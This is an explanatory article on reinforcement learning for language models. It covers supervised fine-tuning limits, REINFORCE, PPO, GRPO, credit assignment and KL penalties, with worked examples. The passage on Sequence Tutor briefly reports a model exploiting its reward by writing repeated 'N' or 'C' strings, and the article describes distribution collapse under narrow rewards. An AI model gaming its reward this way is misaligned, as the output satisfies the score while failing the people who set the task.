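# Reinforcement learning for making a language model write better than it did at the start

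## Language models, supervised fine-tuning and what counts as better text

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program acts, receives a number for the result (the reward), and changes so that high-reward actions become more likely. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acts by writing. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The other common training methods have the model imitate existing text, and a model that only imitates tends to write about as well as the text it copied. Reinforcement learning can take a model past that limit, but how far depends on the reward, the starting model, and what one means by better text.

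*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and becomes a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on a fixed set of prompts with good answers. In the last stage, they use reinforcement learning or a related method to favour answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that has been through SFT, but it can also start from a base model.

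### Tokens, sampling and the probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one word, appends it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position.

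The method for choosing each token is separate from the model itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the text generic and often repetitive. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities gives more variety but also some very odd sentences, because the many rare tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. How well a model writes therefore always depends partly on the sampling settings.

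The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

These products shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in ten billion. Any single long answer is therefore unlikely, even when almost every token in it is likely, but training can shift the combined probability of all the good answers across a vast number of possible wordings. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that greedy decoding does not reliably find the single most probable answer, because a slightly less likely token now can lead to a much more likely continuation.

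### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?". A base model might carry on with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a model after SFT replies that the capital is Paris. SFT achieves this with the same loss function as pre-training, the loss being the number that training tries to make small. For an example answer $y^*$ it is

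$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p(y^* \mid x) = -\log p(y^*_1 \mid x) - \log p(y^*_2 \mid x, y^*_1) - \cdots$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the example answer, with one term for each token. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. In the toy case above, the loss at the next token is 0.82 if the example continues with "all" and 2.5 if it continues with "that". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. In a practice called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct text up to that point, regardless of what it would have written itself.

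Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, identify two mismatches between supervised fine-tuning and its purpose. One is a mismatch of metrics, because the loss measures log-probability while users judge whether an answer is correct, clear or useful. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observe that maximising likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice among synonyms. Suppose an example answer says that a large bridge opened in 1932, and the model gives probability 0.1 to "large" and 0.1 to "1932". The loss is 2.3 in both cases, although the model may assign the remaining probability to "big" and "huge" in the first and to wrong dates in the second. Stiennon and colleagues add that the loss pushes the model to put probability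 on every example answer, including the poor ones.

Ranzato and colleagues explain why ordinary training cannot replace the loss with a direct measure of quality such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. BLEU is calculated from discrete word choices, so it has no gradient, the slope that training uses to work out which way to move each weight. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient from the score, so it can optimise any number that someone can attach to a finished text, though that number may be a poor measure of quality. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that programs that did the wrong thing often had higher BLEU scores than programs that worked.

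The other mismatch is in the text that precedes each token. During SFT the model continues prefixes that somebody else wrote, while in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues named this discrepancy exposure bias and argued that it makes errors accumulate, since one wrong word leads into contexts that training never covered. An early remedy was to mix the model's own words into the training prefixes while keeping the original text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show that the target may then no longer fit the prefix. If the example reads "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

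*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something close to this problem persists in large current models. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running sum. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 steps. When the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a larger share of wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models handled long records better but were no less affected by wrong answers in them.

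Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer reinforcement learning as one possible explanation, and another is that these models work out each turn afresh without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the ordinary models too, so the experiment does not settle how much the training contributed. It also concerns errors across turns of a conversation, whereas exposure bias in the original sense concerns single words.

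*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined a small model trained on text from a much larger teacher model and found that the small model's next-token probabilities differed between contexts it had written and contexts the teacher had written. The paper concludes that training on the teacher's text alone lets errors build up quickly. However, the teacher's predictions also became less reliable over long stretches of the small model's writing, which limits how well a teacher can correct that writing. The general remedy is to train on-policy, that is, on text sampled from the current model. Reinforcement learning does this by design. On-policy distillation, described in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), also does this by having the model write and a teacher supply a target for every token.

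### Writing as a series of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers describe text generation as a decision process. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. An action is the choice of the next token from the whole vocabulary. The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so it involves no chance, unlike a robot's movement or an opponent's reply in a game. The process ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the language model itself, because it already assigns a probability to every next token in every state. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training.

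The reward usually arrives only at the end of a response. A summary gets one score, and a mathematical solution gets 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Researchers therefore often treat the entire response as a single action with a single reward, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relates to a bandit problem. This simplification is convenient, but training still has to adjust hundreds or thousands of token choices using one number, which doesn't show which of them mattered.

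A model also learns nothing from a reward until it earns some of it. Ranzato and colleagues put the vocabulary at about 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which gives at least $10^{40}$ possible sentences. A model writing at random would never produce a good one, so they started with a model that had already learned by imitation. The same constraint still applies. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation in full. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Under an all-or-nothing reward, what a model can learn depends largely on what it could do at the start, though partial credit for near misses can get around this limit.

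### Four meanings of "better"

The simplest claim for a trained model is that its answers earn a higher average reward than before. This is the least surprising kind of success, because training optimises that average, and it is only as meaningful as the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average is the success rate. If the reward comes from a model trained to predict human preferences, its scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

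A win rate avoids the problem of scale. Judges compare two answers to the same prompt, one from each source, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that one source wins. The starting model is the natural comparison for testing whether a model now writes better than it did. Many papers use a human-written reference instead, and a win rate against one can't be converted into a win rate against the other. A win rate also doesn't measure how much a model improved, since a model whose every answer is very slightly better could win every time.

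Writing better than a teacher or a human reference is a more demanding standard, because the model must surpass what it learned to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as SFT examples. After reinforcement learning on human preferences, a model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of comparisons with those summaries, while a model ten times the size that had only SFT won 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning still won about 65% after a correction for length. The posters' summaries were a modest standard, since judges gave their top mark to 23% of them, compared with 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries.

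The last sense of "better" is solving problems that the starting model almost never solved. Even if the model solves none of these, its average score can rise a lot if it becomes consistent at tasks it used to get right half the time. Distinguishing the two kinds of improvement requires looking at many answers to the same problem.

### Best-of-n and pass@k

Best-of-n produces better text by sampling $n$ answers, scoring them, and keeping the one with the highest reward. It is an important alternative to reinforcement learning because it uses the same reward without training the model, but it requires $n$ times as much generation for every prompt. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a system that combined fine-tuning on revised summaries with best-of-64 reached parity with human-written summaries, with a win rate of 50.8% ± 1.9 points.

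Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves, and pass@1 is the average success of a single answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as best-of-k selection by a judge who already knows which answers are right. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A further-trained version solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 samples, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. The 33-point difference is the share of problems for which the model wrote a correct program but the log-probability rule selected an incorrect one.

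To estimate pass@k without too much noise, Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$, are all wrong.

The measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example with two models and ten problems shows. Model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Model B always solves five of the problems and never solves the rest. The chance that A fails all 64 independent attempts at a problem is $0.95^{64}$, or just under 4%.

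| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 50% |
| pass@64 | 96% | 50% |
| Win rate against the other, ties counted as half | 27.5% | 72.5% |

If A were the starting model and B the same model after training, the average reward would have risen tenfold. B would win 47.5% of comparisons, lose 2.5% and tie the rest. B is the better choice for someone who wants one answer and cannot check it, but A is better for someone who has a reliable checker and can make 14 or more attempts, because A can solve all ten problems and B can solve only five. Researchers disagree about how often real training raises the average reward while reducing the number of problems a model can solve. The choice of $k$ matters to that disagreement because "almost never" has no fixed meaning. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a pass@64 of about 6% and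 a pass@5,000 of over 99%.

Training language models on rewards for whole texts has gone through three stages. In 2015 and 2016, Ranzato and colleagues began sequence-level training, using text-overlap scores as the reward. From 2019, researchers used rewards learned from human preferences. Checkable rewards, given for answers that a program can verify, became prominent in 2024 and 2025. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert credits this change to models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

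## How one round of reinforcement learning changes the model

Training repeats the same cycle whatever the reward. The training program draws a batch of prompts, the model writes one or more rollouts for each, and a scoring rule gives every rollout a reward. The program turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected for its prompt. It then adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and rollouts with negative advantages become less likely. The adjusted model writes the rollouts for the next batch.

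*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the training of a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. For each question drawn from a set of about 144,000, the model wrote 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and a reward model scored them. The program then changed the weights once before the model wrote again. The learning rate, which scales each change, was one millionth, so a single round altered the model very little.

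Training works better when each round uses new samples from the current model. In an experiment with a smaller model, *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model. Results were similar early on, when the two models were still nearly identical, but the current model's answers gave clearly better results later.

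### The REINFORCE gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. For a prompt $x$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

To improve the model, the program needs the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute, and the gradient is $\sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. A sample can estimate it, however, if each term contains the probability of its answer as a factor. The derivative of a logarithm supplies that factor. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, it follows that $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and therefore

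$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over answers that the model samples. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, samples an answer, works out which change in the weights would make it more likely, and multiplies that change by the reward. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability. The reward is only a multiplier, so it can be a score without a gradient, such as BLEU.

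The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a model has two possible answers, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10, each with probability one half. A single weight controls the balance, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A sample of A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The true gradient is the average, 0.25. Either estimate is at least twenty times the size of the true gradient, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

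Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. With a baseline of 10.5, A's reward becomes +0.5 and B's becomes −0.5, and either sample gives an estimate of exactly 0.25. The average has not moved, and this is no accident of the numbers. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer, the part that the subtraction removes averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

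The probabilities always add up to one, whatever the weights are. The reward minus the baseline is the simplest kind of advantage. In the example, the baseline cancels all the noise. This is unusual, but a baseline close to the expected reward generally removes much of it.

The running average of all rewards so far is a baseline that takes little compute to maintain. A leave-one-out baseline is, for each rollout, the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt, so it adapts to how hard the prompt is. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used leave-one-out baselines for training runs of 500 and 1,000 steps on mathematics problems.

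### PPO: several steps from one batch

Generating long rollouts is slow, so it is attractive to take several gradient steps on each batch. But the REINFORCE formula assumes that the current model wrote the text, and after one step this is no longer quite true. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a method, PPO, that corrects for the difference and discourages large moves. For each token it computes the ratio between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the old weights that produced the rollout:

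$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$. PPO then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 10% and has a positive advantage gains from increases up to 12%. Beyond that the expression is flat, its gradient is zero, and the token no longer contributes to the update. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it falls below 8%. The minimum keeps the correction active when a token has moved the wrong way. If a good token has dropped to 7%, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and its gradient still pushes the probability back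 up. Clipping does not strictly cap the movement of any token, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

How much clipping matters depends on the setting. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result. Training averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any limit. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human preferences and found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. They argue that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less erratic than those of a robot controller trained from scratch. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate in their dialogue and summarisation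 tests. Later experience with very long answers and different model designs gives more reason for concern about the ratios.

PPO also trains a value function, usually another network about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from the text so far, and uses these predictions to estimate advantages. The simplest advantage for a token is the reward the rollout earned minus the prediction just before that token. At the other extreme, the advantage is the change in the prediction from before the token to after it. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after one token, that token has an advantage of 0.3, whatever happens afterwards. A setting called $\lambda$ moves between these extremes, with 1 giving the first and 0 the second. A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies on accurate predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest rewards at $\lambda = 1$ and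 steadily lower ones as they reduced $\lambda$.

The value function takes a lot of memory because it is a fourth large network, alongside the policy, the reward model and the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value function has to make a prediction at every token.

### GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

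Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value function. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward $r_i$ relative to the group's own mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of the rollout gets this same advantage. The rest of the objective closely follows PPO. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the clipped term

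$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, so for each prompt it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{G\,|y_i|} \sum_{t} m_{i,t} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and the last term penalises distance from the reference model.

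Suppose a question has five possible answers, A to E, and the model gives each a probability of 20%. Both A and E are correct. The model writes four rollouts, which give the answers A, B, C and D. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage of A is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and the advantage of each wrong answer is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows the effect of one gradient step applied directly to the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The step is deliberately large, with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty.

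| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | +1.73 | 20% | 30.0% |
| B, C and D (wrong), each | 0 | −0.58 | 20% | 16.8% |
| E (correct, not sampled) | none | none | 20% | 19.5% |

Answer E is correct but loses a little probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and A's has risen. In a real model the steps are far smaller. The same weights also produce all the answers, so raising A's probability can also raise or lower the probability of similar answers that the model did not sample.

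If all four rollouts had been wrong, or all four correct, every reward would have equalled the group mean and every advantage would have been 0. (The standard deviation would also have been 0, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Only the KL penalty would then contribute to the update, and the model would learn nothing about that prompt from the round. The same is true with leave-one-out baselines, but PPO can still learn from such a prompt because its value function can predict some success where all four rollouts failed, which gives them negative advantages.

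If a model succeeds with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, all $G$ attempts in a group get the same score with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. At a success rate of 5%, this happens to about 66% of groups of 8 and less than 4% of groups of 64. At 1%, it happens to more than half of groups of 64. Very easy prompts waste rollouts at the same rate as very hard ones. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, describes the common response of sampling about one and a half times as many rollouts as needed and discarding the groups whose scores are all the same. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but the model still learns nothing from the problems it always fails.

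GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and if four succeed, each has an advantage of 1. Without the division, these would be 0.875 and 0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division, but notes that a model may have most to learn from a hard problem with one rare success. Dr. GRPO's advantages are proportional to leave-one-out advantages. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, Dr. GRPO gives the success 0.75 and each failure −0.25, while leave-one-out gives them 1 and −0.33.

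Dividing by $|y_i|$ gives each answer equal weight regardless of length. A token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly. DAPO, another variant, weights all tokens in the batch equally.

### One score for thousands of tokens

The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens deserve the reward. Zhang (2026) surveys the problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and puts the length of a single reasoning answer at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agents that browse the web or edit software over many turns often produce 100,000 tokens or more before they receive a single reward. When a model makes a mistake in a solution and then corrects it, GRPO gives the whole solution a positive advantage, so the mistake becomes more likely along with the correction.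 In a failed agent run, dozens of sensible actions get the same penalty as the one wrong action that caused the failure.

The method works anyway because the errors tend to average out. A turn of phrase that doesn't affect success appears in both good and bad rollouts, so over many rounds the updates that make it more likely roughly cancel those that make it less likely. A step that helps appears more often in rollouts with positive advantages, so the updates make it more likely overall. When rollouts are longer, more of them are needed to distinguish this difference from noise.

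Supervised fine-tuning has no such difficulty, because every token in an example answer is its own target. An example of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 targets, whereas a rollout of 1,000 tokens marked right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that having a target at every token often lets supervised fine-tuning learn from fewer samples. *DeepSeekMath* shows how closely supervised fine-tuning is related to GRPO by writing both as the gradient of each token's log-probability times a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, where the text comes from a dataset, and depends on the advantage in GRPO, where the text comes from the model.

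Zhang counted 56 methods for assigning finer credit published between January 2024 and July 2026. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), for instance, uses the model's attention patterns to find the tokens that most influence the final answer, then scales up the reward or penalty for those tokens. Such estimates are hard to check. According to Zhang, a sound test would be to return to the exact state before an action, try a different action, and compare the results. Records of text and rewards alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt, and a value function's predictions can replace the test only if someone has checked them against it.

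### Only sampled text earns a reward

Every term in these formulas comes from a rollout that the model wrote. An excellent answer that never appears in a batch, like answer E in the example, therefore has no reward or advantage, and training cannot favour it directly. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and it still never did after reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. When they first used supervised fine-tuning to raise the rate to 42.8%, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. The update rule could reinforce the quotation, but without the fine-tuning there was no successful rollout to reinforce. Outside help, such as giving the model part of a solution, can also lead to a successful rollout.

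The restriction applies to each round separately. As the weights change, answers that were very rare at the start can become common enough to sample. Partial credit for near misses works through this gradual change.

### Which variants are in use

GRPO and its descendants dominate recent published work. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) calls GRPO and its variants DAPO and GSPO the new mainstream. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* uses GRPO with several modifications and no KL penalty, and reports that other large open systems now omit the penalty too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a large training run at Xiaomi, also uses GRPO. These systems are all openly described, so they are little evidence of what companies with unpublished methods do.

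Many of the modifications deal with the probability ratio. In large runs, some machines keep generating rollouts while others update the weights, so part of each batch comes from an older version of the model. Numerical differences between the generation and training software can distort the ratio further. *MiMo-V2.6* handles this by ignoring any token whose ratio falls outside set limits, with separate upper and lower limits for positive and negative advantages. PPO's rule is looser because it still trains on a token with a positive advantage when its probability has fallen a long way.

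Clipping has a cost for rare tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a useful reasoning step that starts with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the update once it reaches 1.2%. CISPO, a variant that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, limits the ratio as a multiplier but keeps a gradient for every token. GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

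$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a single erratic token has much less influence. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small update can switch a token to different sub-networks and make its probability jump. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports that ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 10 on one such model, while GSPO trained stably. A later run of ordinary GRPO on the same model stayed stable for all 50 steps, so the risk also depends on other settings and how long training lasts.

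## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

The REINFORCE gradient only makes high-reward text more likely. Fluency, variety and relevance survive only if the reward measures them or something else limits how far the model changes. If one answer has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward writes that answer every time, because any probability on another answer lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Even a perfect reward would not prevent it. Researchers have seen reward maximisation make text less fluent or less varied in tasks including translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue.

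With a narrow reward, the text may stop making sense. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a sentiment classifier as the reward for continuing passages from books. The classifier judged only how positive the text was, and they note that training on it without a constraint would produce incoherent continuations. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from it.

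### From melodies to text

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought this remedy from control theory to models that generate sequences. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and 63% of the notes it generated were in excessively repeated runs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of melody, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps, while a frozen copy supplied the original probability of every note. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies to those of the starting model.

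Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the melody rules alone, without the frozen copy. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The models with the penalty stayed closer to real songs over three million training steps. The listening test didn't include the model trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty improved the sound. In a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of letters, the model could exploit the reward by writing "N" repeatedly or a long run of "C", and the researchers had to change the reward to stop it.

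Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with rewards learned from human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to keep the output varied, within the range where the reward model was accurate, and coherent and on topic. Coherence and relevance mattered because they had asked people to judge only style.

### What the KL divergence measures

The penalty is nearly always based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model:

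$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over answers the policy writes. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Small shifts add up over a long answer. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

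The KL divergence is not symmetric. If the reference model writes a certain answer 25% of the time, and the policy drops it and spreads its probability over the other answers in proportion to their original probabilities, the divergence is only 0.29 nats. If the policy instead gives 25% to an answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, the divergence is about 2.9 nats. The penalty is therefore much smaller for dropping a common answer than for adopting a very rare one, which is one reason a penalised model can still lose variety.

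### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift, since each nat costs $\beta$ units of reward. For a given prompt, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

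$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula for $p^*$ and solving for the reward gives $R = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

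$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the weights. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the unique optimum, and the objective's value there is $\beta \log Z$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that the argument relies only on the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. He also notes that the same formula appears in statistical physics and control theory, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the rearranged objective to describe reinforcement learning as moving the policy towards a fixed target distribution.

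Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $p^*$ is the updated belief. This view separates two possible failures of training, a target that does not represent what people want and training that does not reach the target.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to 1.75. Dividing each product by 1.75 gives the second row of the table.

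| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At $\beta = 1$, always writing C scores 2 − 3 = −1, which is less than the 0.35 the reference model scores without any training. The best policy scores 0.56. Without the penalty, always writing C would be the best policy.

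C has the highest reward, but at $\beta = 1$ it is still the least likely answer because it started at 5%. If C had started at one in a million, with A at 70% and B at about 30%, it would reach only about 1 in 50,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. To become as likely as A, C would then need a reward of 6.7 at $\beta = 0.5$, or 13.5 at $\beta = 1$. An answer that the reference model almost never writes stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with $\beta$.

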